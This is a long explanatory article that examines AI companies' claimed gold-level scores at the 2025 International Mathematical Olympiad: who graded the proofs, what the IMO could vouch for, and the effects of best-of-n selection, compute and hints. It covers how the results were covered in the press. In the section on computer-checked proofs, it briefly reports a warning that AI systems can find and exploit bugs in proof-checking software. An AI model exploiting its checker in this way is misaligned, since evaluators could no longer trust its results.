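Google DeepMind's 35 has the best claim to be official among the AI scores announced in July 2025, because the president of the IMO publicly confirmed it. ByteDance says the IMO confirmed its score too. OpenAI chose its own markers, and Harmonic relied on a computer check. As far as anyone has shown, no company went through the full coordination process that gives students their marks. The IMO also said it could not vouch for how any of the companies produced their proofs.

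### The email of 17 July

Dolinar emailed the coordinators about grading AI solutions on 17 July, while they were still grading the students' scripts. Chen wrote on vEnhance that at the 2024 IMO he read scripts from about 3 p.m. to 1 a.m., and that the meetings with leaders started the next morning. In 2025, he thought his own problem was the cleanest to coordinate, while most of the others "had a really rough time".

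Dolinar compared the extra work to having six more students. Six companies attempting six problems each would add 36 solutions to the students' 3,780, or about 1%. But each student has a team leader who has already read their solutions and can explain them, and nobody had decided who would do that for a company.

According to El País, the coordinators refused and gave three reasons:

- The attention at the IMO belonged to the students.
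- They would be working unpaid for large companies.
- The exercise lacked scientific transparency.

The first two objections are to doing the work at all. The third is about whether the marks would mean anything, and two coordinators expanded on it in public that month. One pointed out in a forum post that a student's zero on a problem is still published, whereas a company could keep quiet about a bad result. *IMO 2025*, by an Australian marker, called for someone outside the companies to set the test conditions and publish them.

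Dolinar told El País that the invitation to the companies had come late and that he had only been looking for volunteers. This partly answers the complaint about unpaid work, since anyone could say no, but not the complaint about transparency. If anything, the late invitation helps explain why nobody had written any rules.

Dolinar's idea was itself reasonable, and close to a proper test that Joseph Myers had described on 28 June in Jiang's thread on the Lean forum. In that test, the coordinators who had marked the students' work on a problem would then mark the AI solutions to it, using the same confidential scheme. But Myers had assumed that companies would arrange this well before the contest, and that coordinators would finish with the students first.

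### The closing party

Two days after Dolinar's email, at the closing party, Google's staff asked Arnaud Maret for his verdict on Problem 5.

Two other coordinators described similar scenes. *IMO 2025* reports that employees of "another AI company", not the one that had just announced its result, approached graders at the dinner and asked them to mark solutions "then and there". The coordinator on the forum, who also saw the laptops, presumed that the companies wanted to publish quickly. Both wrote in July 2025, so the El País article cannot have influenced them. Of the three, only Maret identifies the company as Google.

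Thang Luong replied that the IMO's advisory board had directed Google's contacts, and he may well be right. But the board could have told Google whom to speak to even if the coordinators hadn't agreed to be approached over drinks. A coordinator who had turned down Dolinar's request on the 17th would have seen the laptops as a way around the refusal.

Google probably already had an opinion on its proofs. Jiang's thread links to a post on X with a screenshot of a Chinese-language chat, in which someone confirms that DeepMind "is also gold". The post's ID number dates it to about 8:25 a.m. in Queensland on 19 July, more than nine hours before OpenAI's announcement. The chat is only a rumour, but Google had people who could have estimated its score. In its announcement, it thanks 50 experts for "providing data and evaluations". On Saturday night, it still needed confirmation from someone from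 the IMO.

### Who marked what

| Company | Result announced | Who or what checked the proofs | Marking scheme | Published work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 35 | Three former IMO medallists | Not the IMO's, according to Luong | Prose proofs of Problems 1 to 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 35 | IMO coordinators, whom Google did not name | The "same criteria" as for students, according to Google | Prose proofs of Problems 1 to 5 |
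| ByteDance | 30 | Lean, ByteDance's own geometry program, and markers whose work the IMO helped organise | Needed for two points on Problem 1 | Lean proofs of Problems 1, 3, 4 and 5, and a separate geometry proof of Problem 2 |
| Harmonic | Gold-medal level | Computer verification | None needed for a complete proof | Formal proofs of five problems |

### OpenAI's three medallists

OpenAI's score of 35 came from three former IMO medallists, according to Alexander Wei's posts, reprinted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025). The medallists marked each proof independently, and OpenAI finalised the scores once all three agreed. Wei did not name them, but Reuters, on GDN Online, describes them as "external". Myers did not think any of the 91 coordinators in Australia had taken part, so the three medallists had probably never seen the confidential marking schemes.

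Jackson (2025), in *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*, reports that Luong and Mikhail Samin criticised OpenAI at the time for not having its proofs graded on the IMO's official guidelines. (Jackson wrongly calls Samin OpenAI's former chief technology officer.) Luong worked for OpenAI's rival, but this criticism was fair.

However, the missing marking scheme matters less than it seems, because OpenAI claimed no partial marks. It claimed seven points for each of five problems and none for Problem 6, where the model produced no solution. If the five proofs are complete, they earn 35 points with or without the scheme.

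Jackson also reports that the critics concluded nobody could verify OpenAI's claim. That conclusion goes too far, because OpenAI put the proofs online on the day of the announcement, and a mathematician can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it.

One member of the Lean forum said the proofs were so hard to follow that "the score that the AI gets depends on how charitable the grader is". The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, compared their style to an informal talk by an inexperienced speaker who keeps muttering reassurances to himself.

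That worry about OpenAI's procedure is fair. Coordinators also have to read messy scripts, but they compare their decisions across hundreds of students, so if they read one script generously, they have to read the others the same way. OpenAI's three markers graded six problems from one contestant and had no other students' scripts to compare them with.

Sceptics have since read the proofs. One of them, Gary Marcus, is a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the claims made for language models. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, he complains about how little either company disclosed but accepts that both systems answered Problems 1 to 5 correctly. OpenAI's score of 35 is therefore almost certainly right, though unofficial.

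### Google's "official" grading

Google DeepMind used much stronger language, saying that IMO coordinators had "officially graded and certified" its results by the criteria they used for students. Its announcement quotes Dolinar confirming the 35 points and saying that the graders found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. Willison records that Demis Hassabis called it the "first official gold-level performance grading for an AI system" on X.

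Google did not say who the coordinators were, how many took part or how they settled on a mark. It also did not say outright that they used the confidential schemes, though the phrase "the same criteria" suggests they did. A note at the bottom of the announcement says only that the IMO confirmed the answers as "complete and correct solutions", and a good marker could establish that without a scheme.

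Google had documented its 2024 result better in one respect. It named the people who marked the proofs, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, so anyone who doubted the 28-point score could ask them about it.

*IMO 2025* objects to the words "officially graded" and distinguishes between consulting "a couple of individual coordinators" and using a channel that the people in charge of problem setting and coordination have endorsed. The coordinator on the forum was also sceptical, because a verdict given on the spot at a party has none of the safeguards of real coordination.

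Neither coordinator describes how Google's proofs were eventually marked, and the marking may have been more careful than what they saw on Saturday night. But there was little time for it, since Google published about two days after the party, while many coordinators were travelling.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "official". The president of the IMO publicly confirmed Google's score and let the company print his statement, which makes the score official in the everyday sense. But a student's mark becomes official through coordination, in which the Jury, not the president, makes the final decision. There is no sign that Google's score went through that procedure.

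No company could enter the Olympiad. The organisers said in their closing-day statement that invited companies joined a "fringe event", where they presented their work to students. Some of the coverage made Google's position sound more formal than it was. Axios, for example, wrote that only Google had "officially entered the competition". In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* (2025), the mathematician Emily Riehl correctly calls both companies' gold medals "unofficial", a description that applies regardless of who marks the proofs.

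### Dolinar's two statements

In the closing-day statement, Dolinar gave a warning that seems to conflict with his praise for Google. He said the IMO "cannot validate the methods" behind the AI results, including how much computing power a company had used, whether people had been involved, and whether anyone could reproduce the result. The IMO could still say that a correct proof is valid whether a student or an AI model produced it.

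Two days later he confirmed that Google had earned 35 out of 42.

Dolinar had not changed his mind, because he was talking about two different things, whether a proof is correct and how it was produced. A marker who reads a proof of Problem 3 can tell whether it shows that c = 4, but not how long it took, how many failed attempts came before it, or whether an employee tidied up a line. A correct proof gets seven points regardless of how it was produced. The warning was not a reaction to OpenAI either, because the statement mentions an event "later this morning" and OpenAI did not post until the evening.

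This distinction rarely comes up with students. They write their proofs in a supervised exam hall, which gives the IMO grounds to say the work is their own. When it lists a student's score of 35 on its results page, it therefore vouches for both the proofs and the conditions. For Google's 35, the IMO could vouch only for the proofs. All the information about the conditions, including the claim that the model kept to the students' time limit, came from Google.

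Google acknowledges in a note at the bottom of its announcement that the IMO's review did not extend to "validating our system, processes, or underlying model". The note accurately describes what the IMO checked, but it comes after more than a hundred names in the acknowledgements, while the headline says that Gemini "officially achieves gold-medal standard".

Free Malaysia Today's article *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) includes Dolinar's warning that the organisers could not verify the amount of computing power used or rule out human involvement.

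### Can a computer give an IMO mark?

ByteDance and Harmonic wrote most or all of their proofs as code, so they needed human markers much less. Riehl argues that mathematicians should insist on proofs in this form. She writes that a reader of a prose proof has to follow every line, but once a proof assistant has checked the logic, the reader only needs to understand the terms in the statement of the theorem. Myers similarly said that formal solutions are easier to mark, as long as the only possible scores are zero and seven.

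ByteDance Seed (2025), ByteDance's AI research team, announced an "IMO-certified" score of 30 points, with full marks on Problems 2 to 5, two points on Problem 1 and none on Problem 6. On Problem 1, the system found a correct construction but could not finish the proof in the three days ByteDance allowed.

Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, so it can't award two points out of seven. Partial credit depends on the confidential marking scheme, which can be hard to word precisely. For the snail problem in 2024, the scheme gave one point for each of two ideas, and Chen's team had to add an appendix of figures to make clear what counted. An outsider looking at ByteDance's construction couldn't know whether it deserved one point, two or none.

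So the two points on Problem 1 suggest that someone with access to the marking scheme graded ByteDance's work. This fits ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover Announcement*, which thanks the IMO committee for "help with grading" and says the company confirmed its final score with the committee before publishing. That is still only ByteDance's word, and there is no public statement from Dolinar to match the one he gave Google. But inventing it would have been risky, because other invited companies had dealt with the same organisers and could have contradicted it.

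The disputed territory is small in any case. Without the two points, ByteDance would have had 28, exactly the cutoff for silver.

Problem 2 is another exception to the computer check. Seed Geometry, a separate ByteDance program, produced and validated its proof in two seconds, and the company published it as an ordinary document instead of a Lean file. A sceptic would have to trust ByteDance's program or read the proof.

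After the contest, ByteDance let its system search for another four days and completed Problem 1 with a 4,000-line proof, but it did not add the missing five points to its score. In December, ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025) described the July result as "officially recognized". It also reported that a newer model had proved the first five problems in Lean within 16.5 hours, which it said "corresponds to a score of 35/42". ByteDance calculated the 35 itself from complete proofs, whereas it says it confirmed the July score of 30 with the IMO.

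Harmonic used no human markers. It published its proofs on 28 July and presented it as a strength that they "did not require human checking". Its technical report, *Aristotle* (2025), uses the careful phrase "gold-medal-equivalent performance". If a Lean proof establishes exactly what the IMO problem asks for, the claim is reasonable and more secure than any examiner's opinion.

Within two hours of the first message in Meiburg's thread about the broadcast, Myers asked whether Harmonic had given its system the problems in "easy mode, with the answer included". In Problem 3, for example, a student has to discover that the smallest constant is 4 and then prove it. Lean checks proofs of precise claims, and the simplest claim to write down here is that the smallest constant is 4, which gives away the answer. A correct proof of that claim can still leave out part of the student's task, so someone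 has to check the claim as well as the proof.

Myers also warned in June that checking a Lean file is more complicated than it sounds, because AI systems can find and exploit bugs in the checking process. These points mean that a person has to compare the formal statement with the exam paper before awarding seven points to a proof that Lean accepts, but neither is a reason to think that Harmonic's proofs are wrong.

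### The answer that deserved zero

The unnamed coordinator in El País was far harsher than any of these markers and would have given an AI's answer to Problem 5 zero points. El País does not say whose answer it was. It also does not connect the verdict with Maret, though Google's staff had shown him a solution to the same problem. The verdict therefore can't count against Google's seven points.

OpenAI, Google, ByteDance and Harmonic all published proofs of Problem 5, so the bad answer must have been either an attempt one of them discarded or the work of a company that did not announce a score that July. If a company kept its score quiet, that is a good example of what the coordinators meant by a lack of transparency. A student who gave the same answer would have a zero listed on the IMO's website with their name and country.

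## Can the AI scores be compared with the students' scores?

The proofs can be compared, because OpenAI's and Google's models answered the same problems as the students and a marker can read both kinds of script in the same way. But a student who scores 35 does so alone in nine hours with a pen, and nobody outside the two companies knows what resources their models used to reach the same score. Both companies say their models kept to the students' hours. Neither has said how much computing power its model used in that time or how many attempts it made.

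The 2025 scores are out of date, since AI systems got full marks on the 2026 exam, but they still matter for judging what the companies claimed in July 2025.

### What the companies said about their models

Google used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode of its language model for hard problems. An ordinary reasoning model follows one chain of thought to an answer. Deep Think explores several possible solutions at once and can combine them before it answers, which Google calls parallel thinking. Google DeepMind's announcement also describes some preparation for the contest:

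- Google gave the model extra reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts, using data on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving.
- It gave the model access to a curated collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems.
- It added general hints and tips about IMO problems to the model's instructions.

OpenAI described its system as a general-purpose reasoning model. Alexander Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown built it in two months, according to Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Wei and Hsu explained their approach in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). Earlier reasoning models had done best on tasks with one checkable answer, such as a number. A proof can be mostly right, or right but badly written, so the team worked on ways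 to reward a model for output that is hard to grade. Towards the end they also increased test-time compute, which let the model work for hours before answering. Hsu said the gains surprised them. She first thought gold might be within reach when Wei graded the results on an internal test set.

OpenAI says the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours each, read the official problem statements, and had no tools or internet access. Some of its proofs are five to ten pages long.

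OpenAI's model gave no answer to Problem 6. Wei wrote on X that the model "knew" it didn't have a correct solution, which would have been unusual for a model in 2025. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 1,700 incorrect proofs by publicly available models, and only 114 of them included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem. All but five of those came from o3, another OpenAI model. Wei's claim is plausible but hard to check, because he declined to go into detail about the setup. The result would have been the same if a separate program or a person had discarded the weak answers.

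People disagreed at the time about whether OpenAI's model was as general as the company said. That matters a lot for what the result implied about other kinds of work, but not much for the comparison with students. Contestants spend years practising on old olympiad problems, so a model trained on them would have no unfair advantage. The conditions during the exam matter more, but neither company published the number of attempts, the amount of computing power or the full instructions it gave the model.

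### Tao's seven changes to the exam

In a post soon after the contest, Terence Tao illustrated the problem by imagining a national team whose leader can change the format of the exam. The students still write every solution, but a team that might not reliably reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably reach gold under some of the new ones. Tao listed seven changes, most of which have a counterpart in AI testing.

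| Tao's change | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Students get days for each problem, or a machine that speeds up time for them | Normal hours, unknown amount of computing | Normal hours, unknown amount of computing |
| The leader rewrites the problems in an easier form | No | No |
| Students can use calculators, textbooks, proof assistants or the internet | Unclear, because of the collection of solutions | No |
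| All six students work on a problem together | Yes, in effect | Unknown |
| The leader suggests approaches and steps in when a student is stuck | General hints, no sign of stepping in | Unknown |
| The leader submits only the best of the six scripts | Unknown | Unknown |
| A team without a good solution withdraws and nobody hears about it | Possible | Possible |

The "No" entries rest on the companies' own descriptions, which nobody outside has checked.

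Tao's time machine is the most useful of these examples for thinking about AI. A system that follows 100 lines of reasoning in parallel for four and a half hours does 450 hours of work. Google's model did work in parallel, but nobody outside the company knows whether it followed 10 lines of reasoning or 10,000. It finished within the time limit, but we can tell little from that about how much work it did.

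The wording of Google's announcement leaves open whether the model could consult the collection of solutions during the exam or Google used it only in training. Training on the solutions would be like a student's preparation, while consulting them during the exam would be more like using a textbook, which students can't bring. Brown wrote that OpenAI's model used no retrieval, meaning that it did not look anything up in stored documents, but Google's announcement contains no such statement.

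The hints are a smaller worry if they were general. Coaches tell students to try small cases, and nobody objects to a model getting the same advice. But a few extra words can reveal part of a solution. In the discussion under *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, someone asked whether the companies had published their exact prompts and said that a prompt for Problem 4 containing the number 6 would be cheating. Every number that solves Problem 4 is a multiple of 6. There is no evidence that either company did anything like this, but publishing the prompts would have settled the question.

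ByteDance's and Harmonic's results are easier to judge against the students' scores, because their methods openly differed from the exam. Both used Lean, so their systems needed most or all of the problems rewritten, and ByteDance allowed its system three days for Problem 1.

After the contest, a coordinator complained about the last change on the list, silent withdrawal. Kevin Buzzard had already raised it in June in Jiang's thread, saying that nobody knew who would enter or who would keep quiet after a poor result. El País lists six companies as invited, and four of them announced scores in July. The other two may never have made a serious attempt.

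Tao concluded that people should be wary of simple comparisons, either between AI models or between models and students, unless someone other than the competing teams has chosen the test method. The Australian marker behind *IMO 2025* also wanted the method to be chosen independently. Tao said he wouldn't comment on any self-reported score whose method the company hadn't disclosed before the contest, and later added that he wasn't referring to any one result. By that standard, even a complete account from OpenAI or Google in August would have come too late. The timing matters because a company that has already seen its results can choose to describe only its best run.

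### How much difference do extra attempts make?

Submitting only the best of several attempts is called best-of-n selection. In Scientific American, Emily Riehl compares it to students who pool their work and hand in only the best of it.

Take a solver that has a 30% chance of producing a correct proof each time it tries one of five problems. With one try at each, the chance of solving all five is

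$$0.3^5 \approx 0.0024,$$

or about 0.2%. Now give it eight tries at each problem, and a perfect judge who always finds a correct proof if there is one. The chance that all eight tries fail is $0.7^8$, or about 6%, so the chance of getting all five problems is

$$(1 - 0.7^8)^5 \approx 0.74.$$

The solver has gone from a 0.2% chance of gold to a 74% chance without getting any better at mathematics. Much depends on the judge, though:

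| Tries per problem | How the final proof is chosen | Chance of all five | Average score (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No choice | 0.2% | 10.5 |
| 8 | At random | 0.2% | 10.5 |
| 8 | Finds a correct proof, if there is one, 80% of the time | 24% | 26.4 |
| 8 | Always finds a correct proof if there is one | 74% | 33.0 |

These figures leave out partial marks and are calculated as if every try had the same chance of success. In practice, the chance depends on the problem. With extra tries, a model will nearly always solve a problem that it can sometimes solve in one, but more tries don't help with a problem that it can't solve, because the eighth will fail for the same reason as the first.

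Dekoninck and colleagues measured the effect of choosing among several proofs, using OpenAI's o4-mini. The model wrote eight proofs for each of a set of hard competition problems, then chose one. Human judges, who had all competed at the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it, marked the results. Without the choosing step, 26% of the proofs were correct. When o4-mini graded its proofs one at a time and took the best, 36% of the chosen proofs were correct. When it compared them in pairs in a tournament, 47% were correct.

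With perfect selection and the same 26% chance on every problem, eight tries would have given 91%. The real figure was only 47%, partly because o4-mini sometimes chose badly and partly because some problems were too hard for it. That is still a big improvement over 26% for a change that involves no new training.

### Should the model or a person choose?

The protocol Joseph Myers posted in Jiang's thread in June 2025 allowed an AI any number of attempts, but the AI itself had to choose which ones the coordinators should look at. The amount of text it submitted also had to stay within limits like those for a human contestant. Myers ruled out having people select the best of 100 attempts by an AI. Buzzard agreed and said the AI should submit one solution.

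The rule exists because telling a sound proof from a plausible one is a large part of the work. A student with three ideas has to decide which of them holds up, within the time limit and without help. If a former medallist at an AI company makes that decision for the model, some of the score belongs to the medallist. Using a lot of computing doesn't make the score any less the model's own, as long as the model makes the decision itself.

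In 2025, a company that let its staff pick the best proof would probably have had a higher score than one that followed Myers's protocol, because models were worse than people at judging proofs and especially bad at judging their own. Dekoninck and colleagues had four models judge one another's proofs as well as their own, and three of the four did worst on their own. For example, o3 judged 77% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 85% to 88% of the other models' proofs. Pairs of human judges agreed about 90% of the time, and the researchers estimate from this that a single judge was wrong about 5% of the time.

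Nothing suggests that either company did this. Google describes its model as combining its own lines of reasoning into one answer. Jerry Tworek of OpenAI wrote on X that his company's result involved no "evaluation harness", which seems to mean no extra software organising the model's attempts. Epoch AI assumes that both models had a single submission per problem. But a model can produce any number of drafts before a single submission, and a company can also run the whole exam several times and report one run. Neither OpenAI nor Google ruled this out, though a sentence or two would have been enough.

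### One public model, very different scores

Researchers outside the companies could test the publicly available models. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave six of them the 2025 problems. Each model wrote 32 proofs for a problem and judged them against each other in a knockout tournament. The researchers ran this four times for every problem, for a total of 768 proofs per model. Two human judges marked each winning proof, using a marking scheme the team had written.

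| Model | Average score (of 42) | Cost of one run at the paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.0 | $54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | $108 |
| o3 | 7.0 | $56 |
| o4-mini | 6.0 | $26 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 | $132 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.9 | $15 |

No model reached the 19 points needed for bronze, including GPT-5, which came out after the contest and may have been trained on the problems. All the models scored zero on Problem 6 and close to zero on Problem 2. One judge looked through some of the proofs that had lost in the tournaments, found many of them very weak, and estimated that without this selection the models would have scored below 10%, or about four points.

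At first sight, this makes OpenAI's and Google's unreleased models look far stronger than anything the public could use. But two researchers soon got much more out of one of the public models. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, report that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved Problems 1 to 5. They did not retrain it. They put it through this procedure:

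1. The model writes a solution, under instructions that stress rigour and tell it not to guess.
2. It reviews and improves its own work. Gemini had a limit of 32,768 tokens (short pieces of text) for thinking about one request, and it almost always used them all on the first draft, so the second step gave it more time.
3. The same model, with new instructions to act as a strict IMO grader, lists every error and every gap in the argument.
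4. It can then go through that list and remove false alarms.
5. It corrects the solution and returns to step 3.
6. The procedure accepts a solution only if it passes the check five times, and rejects it if serious errors keep turning up.

If a run fails, the researchers start another one.

The first version of their paper drew criticism because the model had received hints to use induction (proving a case from the one before it) for Problem 1 and analytic geometry (working with coordinates) for Problem 2. Huang and Yang argued that hints this general only narrow the search and don't give the model any real insight.

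This is hard to accept for Problem 1, which asks how many of n lines that together pass through every point of a triangular grid can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle. The key is to notice that when n is at least 4, one of the lines must run along a side. Removing that line leaves the same problem with a slightly smaller triangle and one line fewer, so the solver can repeat the step until n = 3 and check the cases by hand. This is a proof by induction, and a student given the hint "induction" would be well on the way to solving the problem. Problems 1 and 2 were also Gemini's weakest of the five in the test by Balunovic and colleagues, with average scores of 1.0 and 0.0 points.

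Huang and Yang then removed the hints, changed nothing else, and solved both problems using more computation. By October they had also solved all five problems without hints using Grok 4 and GPT-5. The hints had reduced the computation needed but weren't necessary, so the critics' main objection doesn't apply to the later versions.

The researchers' score also calls for caution because they checked the proofs themselves and could keep running the procedure on an exam whose solutions were already public. They give the success rate as about 85.7%, which is 36 points out of 42. Five full solutions are worth 35 points, or 83.3%, so they seem to have counted a point for Problem 6, although they say their published attempt at it rests on a false premise.

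Better evidence that the method works comes from a contest for university students held after the code was published. The MathArena team ran the code on the contest's problems. According to Huang and Yang, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% by itself, which would have placed it 92nd among 434 students, and 94.5% with the method, which would have placed it third.

The same model's score on the exam rose from 13 points to about 35 because somebody used it differently. This is close to what Tao had described with his imaginary team. A score of 35 from an undisclosed procedure could therefore come from a very strong model used simply or a weaker one used elaborately, and readers can't tell which from the proofs.

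### Was the 2025 paper a good test?

Epoch AI also argues that the 2025 problems were badly suited to showing progress because their difficulty was so uneven, an objection that would apply even if the companies had disclosed everything. The hardest problem that the models solved, Problem 3, is rated only 25 on Evan Chen's scale. Google had announced in May that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. Only two other IMO problems since 2000 match Problem 6's rating of 50, and no 2025 problem was rated between 25 and 50, where new abilities could have shown up.

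The proofs didn't contain many surprises either. On Problem 3, both models followed much the same steps as Chen's solution. On Problem 1, his solution covers the step from one triangle to the next in a sentence, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI thinks the models needed the algebra because they can't picture the triangle.

Problem 1 was the easiest for students, but Epoch AI notes that no publicly available model solved it in the MathArena tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better on Problem 3, which most students failed. A student and a model with the same total score may therefore be good at quite different things, and the model's score is a poor guide to how it would do on another exam.

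Epoch AI credits the models with reliability. They submitted one proof per problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps. Public models couldn't do that in July 2025.

In June or early July, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* gave only a 5% chance that a language model would solve Problem 3 or 6 or find a qualitatively creative solution. After two models solved Problem 3, Epoch AI explained that it had been easy. This explanation came after the fact, but it holds up because Chen had found the problem too easy before he saw any scripts, and more than 15% of the students solved it. Epoch AI's forecaster says this is the highest share for a Problem 3 in ten years.

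### The million-dollar estimate

Neither OpenAI nor Google has published a figure that would confirm or refute El País's claim that runs like these can cost over $1 million in energy.

The closest thing to a source for this claim is an online commentator's prediction in July 2025, made with 80% confidence, that the run had cost over $1 million in computing. The commentator reasoned that a company would gladly pay that much for a gold-level score, and that getting one for $1 million would become possible before getting one for less. This is a sensible guess about incentives, but it isn't based on any measurement. El País's unnamed sources may have had better information or may have been repeating the same guess.

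If the $1 million figure refers to one attempt at the exam, the word "energy" is almost certainly wrong. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, $1 million buys 10 million kilowatt-hours. To use that much in nine hours, a computer system would have to draw more than a gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. The figure makes more sense as the total price of the computing, most of which is spent on chips, or as the cost of a much longer series of tests.

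The most expensive run by Balunovic and colleagues cost $132, so $1 million would have paid for more than 7,500 of them. The companies' models were surely more expensive to run than the public ones, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

Even a published price might leave out most of the spending. When OpenAI announced a later mathematical result with a computing cost of about $2,000, an expert quoted by Science Media Centre España in August 2026 complained that the company hadn't mentioned its failed attempts. The expert said these don't change the value of a proof but do change the cost of getting it. The expert compared the omission to someone winning €20,000 in the Christmas lottery and mentioning only the €20 winning ticket, when they may have bought €5,000 worth of tickets.

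### Why the scores were impressive anyway

Some commentators thought that objections like Tao's were correct but missed the main point. An ordinary school student with a week, a team of friends and unlimited attempts would still score close to zero on an IMO paper. In the selection example, if the chance of success on each try is zero, the chance of at least one success in n tries is $1 - (1 - 0)^n$, which is zero for every n. Selection can find a correct proof only if the model has written one, so both models must have been able to write correct proofs of all five problems.

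They could also reasonably say that working in parallel is a real ability. A company with enough chips can run 100 copies of a model at once, which no student can match, and this is useful to anyone who wants a problem solved. It might make sense for an AI olympiad to have a separate category for models with limited computing power, but outside a contest the number of copies is mainly a question of cost. Running more copies helps only if the model can also pick out the right answer. A mathematician who receives 100 proofs, one of them correct, still has most of the work to do, which is another reason to prefer Myers's rule.

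Few people had expected the result so soon. In July 2021, the median forecast for the first AI gold at the IMO was 2043. By July 2023 it was 2028, and by July 2024 it was 2026. In early 2022, the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky recorded their disagreement about how likely it was to happen by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, while Yudkowsky, who expected faster progress, put it above 16%. Wei had predicted in 2021 that by July 2025 the best models would score 30% on MATH, a set of much easier school competition problems.

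All this is a good reason to have been surprised by the speed of progress in 2025, but it doesn't show where the models would rank among the contestants, as some of the coverage tried to do. Scientific American wrote that only 26 of the 630 students, or 4%, had outperformed OpenAI's model. The count is right, but another 46 students had the same 35 points as the model, so it could as easily be matched with the 72nd student as with the 27th. Another difficulty with the comparison is that the students had only one attempt each.

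The scores are easier to compare on Problem 6, because any advantage that the companies didn't disclose can only have helped their models. Six students solved it completely, and neither company's model earned a point. In the attempt that Huang and Yang published, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 4048 tiles and tried to prove that no smaller number would work, but the correct answer is 2112.

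## Did the announcements take attention from the students?

El País is right that no AI won a medal at the 2025 IMO, although neither OpenAI nor Google said that one had. Its other complaint, that the companies took media attention away from the students, is harder to judge because people who were at the contest disagree, and neither Dolinar nor his critics in the article give any figures.

### Was the news a lie?

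Fernández de Lis opens with the news that an AI had won an IMO medal, which she says thousands of outlets published. She writes "la noticia es mentira", literally "the news is a lie", but *es mentira* is also an everyday way of saying that something isn't true, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

In that weaker sense she is right about the medal, because no AI was a contestant.

The companies had worded their claims more carefully. Alexander Wei's posts in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* announce "gold medal-level performance", and Google DeepMind used almost the same words. Thang Luong told El País that Google chose its wording on purpose, because it had not competed against the students or received a medal. Even in Fernández de Lis's account, it was journalists who reported a medal-level score as a medal.

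Many of them did, but not all:

- Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* begins with the two companies, which "said their artificial-intelligence models won gold medals".
- TechCentral's *AI wins gold at international maths olympiad* (2025) has the same opening sentence under a blunter headline.
- SiliconANGLE's *New Google AI system wins gold medal in prestigious math competition* (2025) adds that Google's model went through the same evaluation as the students.
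- Entrepreneur's *'Astonishing': AI Models From Google, OpenAI Win Gold Medals* (2025) ends with a summary that mentions only "gold medal scores", which is correct.
- Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* puts the students first, but its subheading has Google and OpenAI earning gold medals.
- The news agency AFP, in a story printed by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2025), also led with humans beating the AI models, and described the AI results as "gold-level scores".
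- Castelvecchi (2025), in *DeepMind and OpenAI models solve maths problems at level of top students*, a news item for Nature, compared the models with gold medallists without giving them medals.

At least two of these mistakes come from the same Reuters story, which other outlets reprinted. Its sentence about the companies also appeared in the South China Morning Post, under the headline *Google and OpenAI's AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*. That sentence misreports what the companies said, but the next one correctly describes the models as crossing "the gold-medal scoring threshold". A longer copy, Ammon News' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition*, also reports that OpenAI "did not officially enter the competition". People who read past the headline could therefore have learned in July 2025 much of what El País reported eight months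 later.

She says nobody corrected the journalists, which may be true of the companies. Luong defended Google's wording to her, but she doesn't report him saying that Google asked any outlet for a correction. But some writers did give readers the correct information, including Emily Riehl, who also called the AI tests a "sideshow" in Scientific American.

The companies are partly to blame for the confusion. Either could have led with its score of 35 points out of 42, but both chose a phrase containing the words "gold medal", which is more impressive and easier to misread. Similarly, a Popular Science photo caption describes DeepMind's silver-level score in 2024 as "a silver medal". Wei also wrote that OpenAI had tested its model "under the same rules as human contestants", which makes the model sound like an entrant.

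But the scores themselves were accurate, and "lie" is the wrong word for that part of the news.

### What did Science choose?

Fernández de Lis also writes that the journal Science chose the news of the medal as one of the year's greatest scientific advances. Science announced its choices on 18 December 2025. The Breakthrough of the Year was the growth of renewable energy, and the runners-up included large language models applied to scientific research, according to the Chinese broadcaster CGTN (2025). A science teacher's blog post, *'How cheap renewable energy is finally flattening emissions'* (2025), lists the headings of all nine runners-up. None mentions the IMO, and the one about AI is "Large language models do science".

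The IMO result was one example in that entry. The Greek newspaper To Vima reports it alongside Google's AI "co-scientist", a system that helps researchers analyse literature and design experiments. Noticias Ambientales' *These are the ten major scientific breakthroughs of 2025* lists it with problems in combinatorics and graph theory that OpenAI's GPT-5 solved.

So El País had some basis for its statement, but Science honoured a wider development that doesn't depend on whether an AI won a medal. Confusion about the medals continued after the summer. To Vima wrote of "gold-level performance", while Noticias Ambientales reported that Gemini had won a gold medal.

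### The case that the students lost out

The coordinators raised this worry before any company had published. Fernández de Lis reports that they proposed the week's delay in their letter to Dolinar because they feared that AI could distract from the importance the IMO has for students.

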